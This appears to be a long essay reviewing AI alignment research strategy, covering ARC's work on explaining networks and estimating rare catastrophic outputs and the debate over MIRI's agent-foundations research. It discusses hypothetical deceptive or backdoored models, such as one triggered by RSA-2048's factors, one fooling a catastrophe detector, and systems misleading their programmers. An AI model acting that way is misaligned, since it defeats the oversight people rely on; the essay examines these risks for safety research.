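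ARC kept working on explanations because there are inputs that no search could find. Neyman and colleagues imagine a model that behaves catastrophically only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a number so large that nobody is known to have factorised it. A red team would have to factorise the number to trigger the behaviour, but someone who understood the network might notice that it checks for the factors. This is Christiano's worst-case reasoning again, and it is a fair reason to continue. It also means the experiment could never have counted heavily against the approach, since being outperformed on ordinary cases does not show that the approach would fail in the worst case.

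### The attempt to beat sampling

In 2025, ARC adopted a more demanding benchmark, random sampling, which estimates a network's average output by running the network on random inputs and taking the mean. With N runs, the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N. ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that, given a good enough explanation of the network, a method that reasons from the network's structure can always do at least as well in the same amount of time. The explanation may be roughly as long as the network's list of parameters and need not be understandable to people.

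This would be trivial if the explanation could just state the answer, so Neyman and colleagues require a single explanation to work for randomly chosen questions about the network. They also require the method to be "mechanistic", which they cannot yet define formally. It roughly means that the method never assumes that unchecked inputs resemble those it has checked.

Suppose that a network takes 20 binary inputs, and that a simple analysis of its structure suggests an average output of 0. When tested on 100 inputs, it outputs 1 every time. A sampling method would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic method would change the estimate only for those 100 of the 1,048,576 possible inputs, giving an average of about 0.0001. It would move to 1 only with an explanation of why the other inputs should behave the same way.

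ARC began with problems much simpler than those a language model poses, such as estimating how often a random point satisfies a set of random geometric constraints. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* covers this problem, random logical formulas, and the permanents of random matrices (a permanent is similar to a determinant).

The most developed result concerns multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which every unit in one layer feeds into every unit in the next. Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied these networks before training, when their weights are still random. Their algorithm describes the activations in each layer by their averages, variances and correlations, including correlations among three or more units. It calculates how these statistics change from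 layer to layer and uses them to estimate the network's average output, without running any inputs through the network.

For a fixed number of layers and a small enough error, the algorithm provably needs less time than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used a more common, non-polynomial one. At a width of 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight, versions that tracked the most complex correlations began to do worse than sampling.

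In the same paper, the researchers returned to rare events. They changed the network's last activation function to output 1 if its input exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, then estimated how often it output 1. With the computation needed for about 5,700 samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero when the probability is below one in 5,700. The algorithm still had a relative error under 30% at about one in 570,000, and it beat every alternative until the probability was nearly as low as one in 57 million.

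This is much better evidence for the mathematics than the transformer experiments were. It is still indirect evidence about safety, because a network with random weights has learned nothing, including how to deceive. When Wu and colleagues used their method to train a small network to imitate another, it worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suspected this was because their guarantees do not extend to partly trained networks.

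### From random networks to trained ones

In 2026, Michael Winer, one of the paper's authors, gave a personal account of ARC's plan. Researchers would watch a model during training and record each piece of structure as the model acquires it. They would turn these records into an explanation, use it to estimate how often the model will cause a catastrophe, and train the model to lower the estimate.

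ARC has not yet worked out most of the plan. Winer wrote that ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning learned structure into an explanation, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag". ARC had spent very little time on real-world data, as opposed to inputs that follow a known formula. He considered choosing what behaviour to reward the most neglected part of the agenda.

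Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, after leaving for a time to work in government. In *Returning to ARC*, he described the plan as two bets. The first, which he thinks is very likely to be true, is that everything a computation does has a good explanation. The second, which he thinks is less than 50% likely, is that finding an explanation for a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network. In the comments, he wrote that ARC could not yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard, and that explaining the models in AlgZoo, a collection of tiny networks trained on simple algorithmic tasks, would be "a huge milestone".

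He gave ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes human researchers obsolete. He estimated that its work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. He also thought that if the plan was going to fail, there was a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. ARC has since opened part of the problem to outsiders through a contest, held with the company AIcrowd, to improve ARC's algorithms for random networks.

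### What the camera story still decides

The camera story has little influence on which problems ARC works on from day to day. No failure story would lead someone to choose the permanent of a random matrix in particular. Winer describes looking at various quantities and types of network and asking how best to estimate each one. He likes that ARC can hand such problems to academics who already know the relevant mathematics.

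The threat of deception limits which solutions ARC will accept. ARC forbids methods from generalising from samples because a deceptive model might behave well on exactly the inputs that people check. Someone who only wanted fast estimates would have no reason for this rule. Winer makes an exception for facts about the outside world, such as how often users ask for help with homework. He argues that training may have shaped a model to fool people, but that nothing has shaped the world that way, apart from deliberate tampering with the data.

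A failure mode also influenced which facts ARC tries to explain. ARC once expected to accept some facts about a network's task without explanation, such as a queen being worth nine pawns. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, objected in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that it was unclear which facts should qualify. Christiano agreed in 2026 that the old position had been "scary". If the value of a queen can go unexplained, so can "the model tells the truth", and a deceptive model could pass as an honest one. ARC now aims to explain everything that happens inside a purely computational system and to accept unexplained facts only about data from outside it. This makes the mathematical problem harder, but ARC accepts the difficulty because of the risk that a deceptive model would pass as honest.

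Hilton, though, doesn't base his argument on any one failure. He told Matolcsi that the best argument for the research was that a formal framework for heuristic arguments, developed far enough to apply to neural networks, would probably be useful for something. He described anomaly detection and low probability estimation as proofs of concept that were "subject to revision". This is close to the general-understanding argument. Yet when Matolcsi asked for a worthwhile application that avoided the problem of brute regularities, Hilton looked for one and conceded that no realistic alignment application could. Looking for an application had revealed a gap that the mathematics alone had not, and Hilton concluded that ARC should give the problem some attention sooner than it had planned.

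Hilton's overview, *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, derives the need for heuristic explanations by working backwards from alignment. A commenter worried that ARC was too attached to its intended uses for them, and thought that no result yet justified relying so heavily on them. The commenter argued that some of the most useful mathematics in physics came from patterns already observed in real materials, so ARC should work upwards from real networks. Hilton said this was probably the best critique of the agenda he had read. He defended the search for a mathematical account of explanation but was less committed to basing it on independence, and said that ARC had focused too much on specific formal requirements in the past.

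ARC's current work also leaves the original failure unsolved. Low probability estimation needs a detector that recognises a catastrophe. If an AI can fool the detector as it fooled the cameras, ARC might correctly estimate that the detector will almost never go off and still underestimate the risk of catastrophe. Anomaly detection was supposed to solve this problem, but Winer lists it as optional and "mostly on the back burner". He wrote that nobody had stated it as a well-defined conjecture, and that he could not begin to explain how it would work. Christiano still expects explanations to help define what a model should be trained to do, but he has put little recent effort into the question because he thinks ARC is more likely to get stuck on finding explanations at all.

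## The argument that general understanding helps against many failures

MIRI had long defended its own theoretical research, highly reliable agent design (HRAD), with an argument much like Hilton's for ARC's research. HRAD covers logical uncertainty, decision theory and how an agent could trust a more powerful successor. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) call it one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety.

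One of the clearest statements of MIRI's argument comes from a sceptic. Daniel Dewey and his colleagues at the Open Philanthropy Project spent more than 100 hours trying to write down a detailed case for HRAD, partly in conversation with MIRI. The detailed versions didn't capture MIRI's views well or persuade him, so Dewey (2017), in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, fell back on a simpler one:

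1. Advanced AI will have a huge effect on the world, and people may be unable to correct some systems once they become capable enough.
2. Designers who lack a satisfying account of how an AI system should reason and make decisions will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment.

If all three are true, designers without such an account will probably cause a catastrophe, so they should start by working one out. Dewey pointed out that this case depends on the value of understanding for avoiding "unknown unknowns", problems nobody has thought of, and not on any specific failure or how a failure relates to a particular problem in HRAD. He compared HRAD to basic science, which can give engineers a language for stating what a system will do in different circumstances and help them design better tests.

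The premises imply that designers need a satisfying account of reasoning, but not that HRAD will provide it. Dewey agreed that existing theories were unsatisfying and that some design mistakes would be catastrophic, but he doubted that HRAD would apply to the AI systems people were likely to build. As he understood MIRI's position, other kinds of basic science might also work, but MIRI knew of none that looked as valuable as HRAD.

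### Soares's reply

Nate Soares (So8res) thought Dewey's summary of MIRI's reasons was decent, but he reworded its third premise. In his version, designers can make many early mistakes that seem small but leave the resulting system extremely difficult to align.

Soares compared these mistakes to a design decision in the programming language C. In the early 1970s, its designers chose to mark the end of a text with a zero instead of storing the text's length in front of it. A program that copies text may therefore keep copying until it reaches the zero. If the text is longer than the space reserved for the copy, the program overwrites whatever comes next in memory, and an attacker can sometimes use this to take control of the computer. Soares noted that the decision was still a major source of security holes decades later.

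The comparison supports his version of the third premise, since one small choice led to many separate failures. It supports the second premise less, because a lack of theory does not explain the choice. Programmers already knew how to store a string's length first, as BCPL, an ancestor of C, had done.

Soares did not expect advanced AI to be free of bugs or to come with a proof of safety. He thought a serious flaw would most likely keep the system from working. If a careful team asked MIRI how its project would probably fail, MIRI would say that the team might be unable to build advanced AI at all, or might easily see that its system was misaligned but be unable to fix it in a reasonable time. Dewey found this particularly helpful. It suggests that theory matters partly because a team already in trouble would struggle to invent it from scratch.

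Soares also gave less weight to unknown unknowns than Dewey had. He wrote that MIRI often focused on categories of failure that it considered easy to foresee. It chose basic problems because it expected each one to help with many failures, not because there was a "one-to-one correspondence" between problems and failures. For example, MIRI had no concrete failure in mind when it worked on logical uncertainty. It expected any system that reasons realistically about the physical world to face logical uncertainty, and it thought people would need to understand that reasoning to ensure that the system pursued the goals they intended.

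This confused Dewey, who had previously concluded that failure modes were the wrong way to understand HRAD. Soares was now saying that MIRI often focused on foreseeable failure modes, yet in the example of logical uncertainty, MIRI seemed to be choosing a problem without considering concrete failures. Dewey asked for an example or two of failures that some HRAD topic would address.

Soares and Dewey had discussed this before. In 2016, Soares wrote that Dewey's early questions were about which failure advanced AI systems would exhibit if, and only if, their programmers did not understand logical uncertainty. Soares regretted trying to answer such questions directly. He thought he should have told Dewey at once that MIRI mostly didn't choose research to address a specific failure, and that looking for such a link was not "a good heuristic" for finding research relevant to long-run safety.

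In 2017, Soares answered Dewey's request with a clarification. He did not want to give the impression that nobody could predict how AI might go wrong, that such predictions were unimportant for choosing research, or that the best plan was to study AI in a general and fairly undirected way. He wrote that several predictable kinds of failure heavily influenced all of MIRI's research decisions:

- A system may settle on extreme solutions.
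- A system's goal may match what people want while the system is weak, then diverge from it as the system becomes more capable.
- A system that models its programmers' beliefs may have an incentive to mislead them, if their mistakes would help it reach its goal.

Soares wrote that MIRI would have had different priorities if it had expected very different failures. He used research on counterfactual reasoning, which concerns what would happen if an agent acted differently, as an example of how basic research could help. He argued that understanding this reasoning would improve people's general understanding of the first advanced AI systems. People would then be more likely to find ways to deal with deception, extreme solutions, unstable goals and other problems.

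The clarification brings Soares closer to the loose form of the failure-mode requirement, because he names failures and says that understanding would make them less likely. But he doesn't explain how a theory of counterfactuals would help anyone catch or prevent deception, the connection Dewey was looking for. He also doesn't give an example of a basic problem that MIRI would drop if it expected different failures. Without one, it is hard to tell how much the list of failures affected MIRI's choices.

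### Reasoning that designers do not understand

Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI, described the danger in more detail after talking to Soares. She distinguished a system's top-level reasoning, which its designers understand, from the subsystem reasoning it produces, which they do not understand by default. In the Go program AlphaGo, the top level includes the search through possible moves and the procedure for learning from games against itself. Subsystem reasoning is whatever the neural network does to suggest a move, which might involve some prediction of the consequences.

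Taylor also imagined a program that breeds strategies for playing video games. It keeps the strategies that score well and combines them to make new ones. The designers understand this selection process. But with enough computing power, it might produce strategies that plan ahead in ways the designers do not understand, and these could come to dominate the system.

Taylor described the concern that the first AI systems powerful enough to change the course of history will be good at planning how to bring about outcomes, and that ordinary AI development will put this planning in subsystems with more or less random goals. HRAD researchers hope to prevent this by discovering a simple core of good reasoning that designers can build into the system's top level. People would still have to direct that reasoning towards the right goal, so HRAD would not solve the whole alignment problem.

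Taylor's account is a broad failure story about a mechanism that could cause many different disasters, so research that addressed the mechanism would meet the loose form of the requirement. The account also shows what could make HRAD unnecessary. People might do the planning themselves and use AI only as a tool. The algorithms that designers understand might remain dominant, as Taylor thought they were in AlphaGo. Or researchers might learn to align systems whose planning happens in a subsystem, which was Christiano's aim.

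Soares said he would worry less if designers had to understand good reasoning before they could build a highly capable system. He feared that they could build one without that understanding and then find it much harder to align. Today's language models partly support his concern, because developers can train them without understanding how they reason.

But the danger of reasoning that nobody understands doesn't by itself justify studying decision theory. Taylor acknowledged that nobody had made a clear case for MIRI's topics as the right way to study good reasoning. Researchers could instead think about how to train systems that plan, for example. She attributed MIRI's focus mostly to intuitions that were hard to argue for explicitly.

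In *Embedded Curiosities*, MIRI's Garrabrant and Demski say they don't draw a direct line from most of their research problems to specific failures. They point out that evolution built human brains by brute-force search, without understanding them, and they think AI researchers are similarly unlikely to work out most of the missing concepts just by trying to make systems more capable.

Garrabrant and Demski also see a practical advantage in sometimes setting failures aside. They argue that researchers who think only about practical impact may be tempted to rely on shaky premises to reach firmer conclusions sooner, whereas curiosity encourages researchers to recheck those premises. Garrabrant and Demski add that curiosity isn't their ultimate reason for choosing these problems, and they describe much of the research with more direct applications as excellent.

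### When a small effect on many failures is worth more

The value of helping a little with many failures depends on how likely each failure is. Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI project could end in any one of ten catastrophes, each with a 2% chance, and that no two can happen together. The total risk is then 20%. Research that halves the risk of one catastrophe lowers the total by 1 percentage point. A theory that cuts every risk by 6% lowers the total by 1.2 points (6% of 20).

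But the theory helps only if it applies to the system that people build. If the probability of this is *p*, the theory saves 1.2*p* points on average. This exceeds the 1 point saved by the targeted research only if *p* is greater than 1/1.2, or about 83%. The threshold would be lower if the targeted research might fail too, since this calculation assumes it is certain to work.

Now suppose that one catastrophe has an 11% chance and the other nine have 1% each. The total is still 20%, but halving the largest risk lowers it by 5.5 percentage points. Even if the theory were certain to apply, it would have to cut every risk by more than 27.5% to reduce the total by more.

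If nobody has thought of the largest risk, targeted research can at most halve one of the 1% risks, which saves half a percentage point. The theory saves more if it has at least a 42% chance of applying and works as well on the unforeseen catastrophe as on the others.

| How the 20% risk is divided | Points saved by halving the largest known risk | Points saved by cutting all risks by 6% | Chance of applying that the theory needs |
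|---|---|---|---|
| Ten risks of 2% | 1 | 1.2 | About 83% |
| One known risk of 11%, nine of 1% | 5.5 | 1.2 | It cannot win |
| One unforeseen risk of 11%, nine known risks of 1% | 0.5 | 1.2 | About 42% |

The case for general understanding is therefore strongest when there are many failures of similar size, or when nobody can describe the largest one. Soares's emphasis on foreseeable categories makes the second possibility less central to his argument. It also suggests a third kind of research, aimed at a whole category, which might save more than either of the others. The result depends heavily on the 6%, and neither Dewey nor Soares estimated how much a better theory of reasoning would reduce any particular risk.

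### What would count against the argument

A theory that might help with unspecified future failures is difficult to test. Dewey suggested that earlier, weaker AI systems could provide evidence. If a lack of basic understanding exposes people to many unforeseen failures, some will probably appear in these systems, and researchers could then notice them and connect them to the missing theory. Dewey didn't think this was guaranteed, because a system might behave well until it was powerful enough to resist correction. Still, it would be evidence against the argument if researchers kept solving alignment problems without a better theory of reasoning, and evidence for it if no practical fix worked on a problem until someone cleared up a confusion about reasoning.

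Dewey also suggested using HRAD to study how existing AI systems could fail. AlphaGo has to choose a move without calculating everything that could follow, so it implicitly deals with logical uncertainty. If researchers used a theory of logical uncertainty to find a weakness in such a program, they would show that the theory could help with a system other people had designed.

A commenter on Dewey's post offered a precedent from software in which several processes share data. These processes can change the data in the wrong order or wait for each other forever. Temporal logic lets programmers state exactly what should happen, for example that a process that requests a resource will eventually get it. They can use it to design and check the program, even though it doesn't describe the program's memory use or what its users see. This shows that a theory can help with a class of failures without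 describing the entire system. In the commenter's account, though, people developed temporal logic to deal with failures they already knew about.

The argument also risks justifying almost any research. Someone could claim that neuroscience, economics or the study of programming languages would help people understand AI in general. Rice (2020), in *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux*, collected statements from MIRI researchers that he read as a case for becoming less confused about reasoning, even if the resulting theory was imprecise. That aim does not by itself favour MIRI's approach. One commenter welcomed the aim but wanted the work to draw more on cognitive science and less on mathematics and logic.

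Another commenter on Rice's post proposed a way to narrow the choice. Researchers would estimate what the mainstream AI community will have discovered by the time it builds human-level AI, then work out the minimum they would have to add to align it. They would favour problems that are likely to be part of that minimum and that they could start on now. Among these, they would prefer problems whose solutions would help with the rest of the work and be less likely to speed up human-level AI. This test excludes a great deal of basic science without requiring researchers to name a failure mode. But it does require them to forecast what other people will discover, which may be just as hard.

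### The dispute over "we are confused about agency"

People who work on agent foundations often justify the work by saying that "we are confused about agency". A 2026 essay, *We are confused about agency*, criticises this phrase from within the field. It compares agency to biological life, which has some general principles but many different mechanisms, and says that existing fields probably already contain most of the necessary concepts. It therefore recommends that safety researchers concentrate on the confusions that matter for safety, such as what it would mean for people to be able to read an AI's knowledge, or for one system to reliably allow another to correct it. It still recommends that a few very capable people tackle the general confusion directly.

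One commenter called this a bad model of scientific progress. The standard theory of agency describes an agent that maximises expected utility, meaning it chooses the action with the best average outcome by its own standards. The commenter thought this theory's anomalies pointed to a much better one, and that researchers should follow the clearest anomalies wherever they led. Before Einstein, physicists could have wrongly defended their concepts of space and time by pointing out how many accurate equations used them.

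The essayist replied that Einstein had started with a specific problem, the fact that observers moving at different steady speeds all measure the same speed of light. The essayist also saw no reason to expect an elegant theory of agents with limited computing power. The commenter accepted that the argument depended on such a theory existing. Another participant defended the argument by saying that a complete theory of limited agents should become a theory of unlimited ones as the limits disappear. The essayist pointed out that this is only a condition an elegant theory would have to meet, which doesn't show that one exists.

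Following anomalies helps with the worry that the argument could justify any research, because it directs research to where a theory visibly breaks down. But an anomaly in a theory of agency may have no bearing on whether an AI system is dangerous. The essayist thought it was a strategic mistake to study what a mind is when the real target is something like trust.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who once worked at MIRI, replied that a mind may change itself, so researchers need to understand minds in general to know which parts of it will last. He was defending the study of agency as a whole, but his reply also suggests a specific failure, in which an AI modifies itself and loses the property that made it safe. Researchers could study which properties survive such changes without first resolving every confusion about agency.

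Another commenter wanted an understanding of AI like the one nuclear engineers have of power plants. Those engineers know the physics well enough to predict how a plant could fail and prepare for it. If AI is similar, then under the failure-mode requirement researchers must describe failures before they have the theory that would reveal them. This is a good objection to applying the requirement to unforeseen failures, but a weaker one for failures such as deception, which researchers can already describe.

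The same disagreement arose in *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations*, a discussion between Ammann, Gietelink Oldenziel and MacDermott (2023). MacDermott argued that most accounts of misalignment involve agents pursuing goals that people don't want them to, and that existing theories of agency don't help much in understanding or avoiding this. He thought better theories were feasible, mainly because few people had spent much time looking for them. His argument is more specific than the one Dewey reconstructed, because it starts from a class of failures. Its weakest part is the claim about feasibility, since a lack of effort shows only that the question is still open.

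Nora Ammann warned that some researchers become absorbed in "the puzzles of agency" without connecting them to AI risk. She wanted the risk to guide which questions they asked. MacDermott agreed, and added that experts from other fields might build an entire research agenda on an idea whose flaw would be obvious to an inexperienced researcher who had read widely about alignment.

A commenter on *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations* wanted more people to puzzle about agency. If researchers all work backwards from particular alignment problems, they may think too much alike and miss surprising facts about agents that those problems would never lead them to look for.

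Another commenter compared agent foundations to climate science. Climate scientists may choose a question because the answer could help reduce the harm from climate change, and they should keep checking that this is still true. But while working on it, they mostly try to understand the climate, and a climate journal would not normally reject a paper for having no clear application. That standard is sensible for individual papers within a research programme. However, climate scientists can observe the system they want to understand, while agent foundations researchers have to argue that future AI systems will resemble the agents in their theories.

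## Whether a general theory of reasoning can apply to the AI systems that get built

The general-understanding argument works only if a theory of reasoning can help with the AI systems that developers actually build. Supporters and critics of HRAD disagreed about this partly because they had different ideas of what HRAD was meant to produce. In *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux*, Issa Rice separated three possibilities:

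- HRAD makes people less confused about reasoning. The result may be no more than a set of rough ideas, but these still help developers to avoid, notice and fix safety problems.
- HRAD produces a theory precise enough to build an agent from the ground up. Developers then use whatever methods are safest, even if these are not mainstream machine learning.
- HRAD produces a theory precise enough to predict roughly what any agent will do, including one that somebody else has built from an opaque neural network.

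Rice used logical notation to show how much more a theory must achieve to predict every agent than to help people build one they understand. Let P(x) mean that people can understand and predict agent x in a satisfying way. Building an agent they understand requires P(x) to be true of at least one agent, or ∃x P(x), while predicting every agent requires it to be true of them all, or ∀x P(x).

Rice and Manheim later named these cases deconfusion, precise specification and prediction. They added a more modest case, incidental utility, in which HRAD is useful but need not be the most important research. For example, Wei Dai argued that decision theory could help people understand how a flawed decision procedure might make an AI system fail. He names a class of failures, so his argument meets the loose form of the failure-mode requirement. But Dai stopped working on decision theory, partly because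 he worried that it might advance AI capabilities.

Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who argued for the prediction case, though the alignment researcher John Wentworth was working towards a theory of that kind. He compared it to statistical mechanics, which in principle adds nothing to quantum mechanics but in practice lets physicists predict things they could never calculate from quantum mechanics alone. A commenter on Rice's post doubted that anyone could have such a theory ready while advanced AI was still a new technology.

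### What would make HRAD the top priority

Rice combined his three cases into a single formula for the view that HRAD is the overwhelming priority in technical alignment research:

A and (B or (C and D) or E)

He did not assign probabilities to the five claims. The ones below are invented, and the calculation treats the claims as independent.

| | Claim | Probability | Result if the claim is false | Result if the claim is true |
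|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Research on making machine learning safe is not promising | 0.5 | 0 | 0.31 |
| B | Even an imprecise theory of rationality helps to align advanced AI | 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| C | People can find a precise theory of rationality | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| D | People can use a precise theory to help align advanced AI | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| E | People can find a precise theory that predicts any agent | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.50 |

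The chance that C and D are both true is 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. The chance that all three routes fail is therefore 0.8 × 0.91 × 0.95, or about 0.69, which leaves a 0.31 chance that at least one works. Multiplying by 0.5 for A gives about 0.15.

With these numbers, the result depends most on B, rising to 0.50 if B is true and falling to 0.07 if it is false. Proving that a precise theory exists would raise the result much less, because people might still be unable to use the theory. E could raise the result as much as B could, but few people expect E to be true.

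The claims are not really independent. A theory that could predict any agent would be a precise theory, so E would make C almost certain. The formula also assumes that a predictive theory would be useful once people had it, which Rice and Manheim acknowledge a critic could deny. Their revised formula adds the condition that AI safety matters. If that condition has a probability of 0.9, the result drops from 0.15 to 0.14.

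A affects only whether HRAD comes first, not whether its theories would apply to real systems. The number for judging relevance is therefore 0.31, which is twice as high.

### How far an imprecise theory carries

Rohin Shah rejected B, and Rice's notes on the debate, *Something like realism about rationality*, reconstruct his argument from three premises. The first is that it is very hard to use a relatively imprecise theory to build things two or more levels above it. The second is that advanced AI is at least two levels away from HRAD, since a theory of reasoning would first have to help with machine learning, and machine learning would then have to lead to advanced AI. The third is that MIRI's theories will always be relatively imprecise.

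Rice calls these steps levels of indirection, to distinguish them from the levels of abstraction in a computer. A programmer can write a web page without thinking about transistors, because the transistors, the logic gates and the programming language each behave almost exactly as the next level requires. If each were only roughly reliable, the errors would build up and the page would not work. Shah accepted that a rough theory of rationality might let people say some interesting things about AI systems, but he did not expect many.

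Rice defined a precise theory as one that can scale to two or more levels, and an imprecise theory as one that can scale to at most one level. These definitions make Shah's first premise true automatically, so the disagreement is over whether theories of reasoning must be imprecise in this sense, and whether two is the right number of levels.

David Manheim objected to the definitions in a comment on Rice's post. He argued that every extra level loses some predictive power, however good the theory is. Physicists can move between levels because they know how much precision they lose. Similarly, economists who assume that people are rational know the assumption is false, but they can partly estimate how false it is. Behavioural economics describes people more realistically, but economists struggle to build models of whole markets from it because they can't quantify its errors.

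Suppose a theory's estimates may be wrong by a factor of 3 at each level, and so by a factor of 9 after two levels. An engineer who knows this can still use the theory by leaving a tenfold safety margin. If the engineer didn't know how large the error could be, they couldn't choose a margin, even if the theory were more accurate.

Shah agreed, in a separate discussion, that known error bounds would make it easier to build on a theory. But he would have been surprised if theories of rationality had bounds tight enough to be useful, since even theories of how neural networks generalise mostly lacked them. Manheim's test is better than asking how mathematical a theory looks, but it is demanding, because researchers have to compare a theory of reasoning with neural networks to find out how wrong it is about them. ARC can do this for its estimates of random networks, and can see the estimates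 get worse as the networks get deeper. Rice and Manheim nevertheless kept the two-level definition in their joint paper.

### Momentum and biological fitness

In 2018 Richard Ngo considered how precise a theory of reasoning could be by asking whether reasoning is more like momentum or more like biological fitness. Momentum is mass times velocity, and physicists can prove things about it. Fitness is just as important to biology, but no simple equation gives an organism's fitness in terms of its basic traits, because fitness depends on the whole organism and its environment. Ngo called the view that reasoning is like momentum "realism about rationality". He doubted this view, and said his doubts about agent foundations were closely tied to it.

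Abram Demski denied that his case for agent foundations depended on realism, and giving up realism altogether would hardly have changed his mind about the research. He did not think there was "a true rationality out there in the world", or a true decision theory. He worked on agent foundations because he was still confused about what people use those words to describe, and AI safety seemed fairly hopeless to him while that confusion lasted.

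If Demski is right about his own reasons, his case depends mostly on B. Shah challenged B by comparing rationality to fitness, arguing that a better mathematical understanding of what makes particular organisms fit had done little to help people build things. Ben Pace replied that medicine must have gained a great deal from knowing that natural selection had shaped every part of the body. Shah thought this insight would have had little influence without the mathematics of natural selection and the discovery of genes, which made precise predictions possible. Neither had historical evidence to hand. It would help to have cases in which a rough theory, without later mathematics, made an engineered system safer.

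Demski also expected that people would eventually be able to build agents from the ground up, a much stronger claim. According to Rice and Manheim, he did not necessarily see this as the goal of his own work.

Vanessa Kosoy, whose alignment research draws on the mathematical theory of learning, defended something closer to realism. Kosoy agreed that human intelligence is messy, because it contains many accidents of evolution and biology, but argued that a general theory of intelligence can leave them out, just as a general theory of planets is simpler than a detailed description of Earth. Learning theory already does this to some extent. For some algorithms, researchers can prove how well they will predict new cases after seeing a certain amount of data. Kosoy thought deep learning lacked a comparable theory because the field was young, and pointed out that people built engines before they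 had thermodynamics.

Ngo replied that, as far as he knew, learning theory had not been important to the success of deep learning. Kosoy said it had played a minor part. Deep Q-learning, for example, trains a neural network to choose actions by trial and error, and adapts an older algorithm that has mathematical guarantees. This example supports both sides, because the theory led to a practical method, but the guarantees do not generally hold once a neural network is involved.

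Another critic objected that algorithms tend to get more complicated as they get better. The ordinary method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ steps. A method that takes about n^2.8 steps is more complicated, and one that takes about n^2.4 is far more complicated. Kosoy answered that the simple method is good enough if the number of steps only has to stay below some fixed power of n. So there could be a simple theory of what makes learning possible even if the best systems are very complicated. But the safety risks may come from those complications.

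### Dewey's estimates

In *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work*, Daniel Dewey estimated that if HRAD reached maturity and people did relatively little other alignment research, there was a 20% chance it would significantly help developers build aligned systems around the time advanced AI became possible. He lowered this to about 10% to account for other research, and considered that the right figure for funding decisions.

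His main reservation was that he could find no case in which a complete axiomatic description of an AI system had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in it. The closest precedents were Solomonoff induction and AIXI. Solomonoff induction is an ideal prediction method that considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far. It weights an n-bit program by 2⁻ⁿ, so a 10-bit program counts about a thousand times as much as a 20-bit one. AIXI is an ideal agent that uses the same weights to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. Neither can run on a real computer, because each would have to consider infinitely many programs.

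Two accomplished machine learning researchers told Dewey that AIXI inspired their work, but he thought this was a much weaker benefit than MIRI hoped for. He also suspected that HRAD's descriptions would take too much computing power to use directly, and that practical approximations would lose most of the properties that made the originals attractive.

Nate Soares replied that AIXI had limited influence partly because it combined ideas the field already used, such as complexity penalties and tree search, so people who knew those ideas gained little from the combination. He thought the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes was a better example of useful theory. Machine learning researchers use Bayesian reasoning to justify their methods, and he expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to be useful in a similar way.

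Soares's examples show that general theories have shaped computing, which is a good answer to anyone who thinks theory never reaches practice. They are a weaker answer to Dewey, who wanted to see a complete description of an ideal agent used on a real system, whereas people can apply Bayes' theorem to one small problem at a time.

Dewey's other reservation was that few AI researchers strongly supported HRAD. In 2016, Open Philanthropy had five HRAD papers reviewed by seven computer science professors, a graduate student and its technical advisers. It concluded that the research had little potential to reduce the risk compared with other technical work, but called this conclusion "particularly tentative". Some advisers thought that versions of MIRI's approach could have significant value, and some reviewers found individual papers novel and impressive.

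MIRI worked outside universities and wrote in an unfamiliar style, so Dewey considered whether the reviewers had misunderstood its work. There was a precedent in MIRI's decision theory, which he was fairly sure was a major advance in philosophy although few professional philosophers supported it. But a few philosophers had studied the decision theory seriously, and he could rely on them. He had nothing equivalent for HRAD as a science of AI, and the reviewers' descriptions of the papers seemed accurate to him. The reviewers' judgment was probably most reliable for AI systems like the ones they already knew.

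The drop from 20% to 10% came from Dewey's view that other research was about 75% likely to be more promising, especially training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. A commenter worried that Christiano's version of this approach looked better only because it had received at most a tenth as much public discussion as MIRI's.

Christiano answered that his approach was easier to criticise because it was more concrete, and that many of its problems would also arise for MIRI. Solomonoff induction has reliability problems analogous to those of machine learning, and the most promising solutions seemed to apply to both. He thought this was good news for the applicability of MIRI's research. This overlap suggests that theorists could start with a failure that both an ideal reasoner and a neural network would have, and look for a solution in the simpler setting.

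### After neural networks came to dominate

Dewey thought HRAD was especially unlikely to apply if advanced AI arrived soon, because such AI would probably resemble the machine learning of 2017. Much of his remaining hope for HRAD came from the possibility that advanced AI would look quite different from that. Large neural networks have since dominated the field, and MIRI has ended this line of work.

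Ngo, who now works on agent foundations, accepts this part of the sceptics' case. In the second post of *What just happened*, he writes that Christiano was right to expect "prosaic" AI, which people would build without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. This weakens the precise specification case, since developers have not waited for a theory that would let them build agents from the ground up. But if D in Rice's formula falls from 0.3 to 0.05, the result only drops from 0.15 to 0.13, because most of it came from B.

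Ngo argues that Christiano and MIRI both treated an understanding of intelligence mainly as a way to build aligned AI from scratch, and overlooked that people could also use it to align neural networks built without it. Developers would not have to change their methods for this, but it would work only if rough ideas are enough or if people can use a theory to make predictions about systems designed without it.

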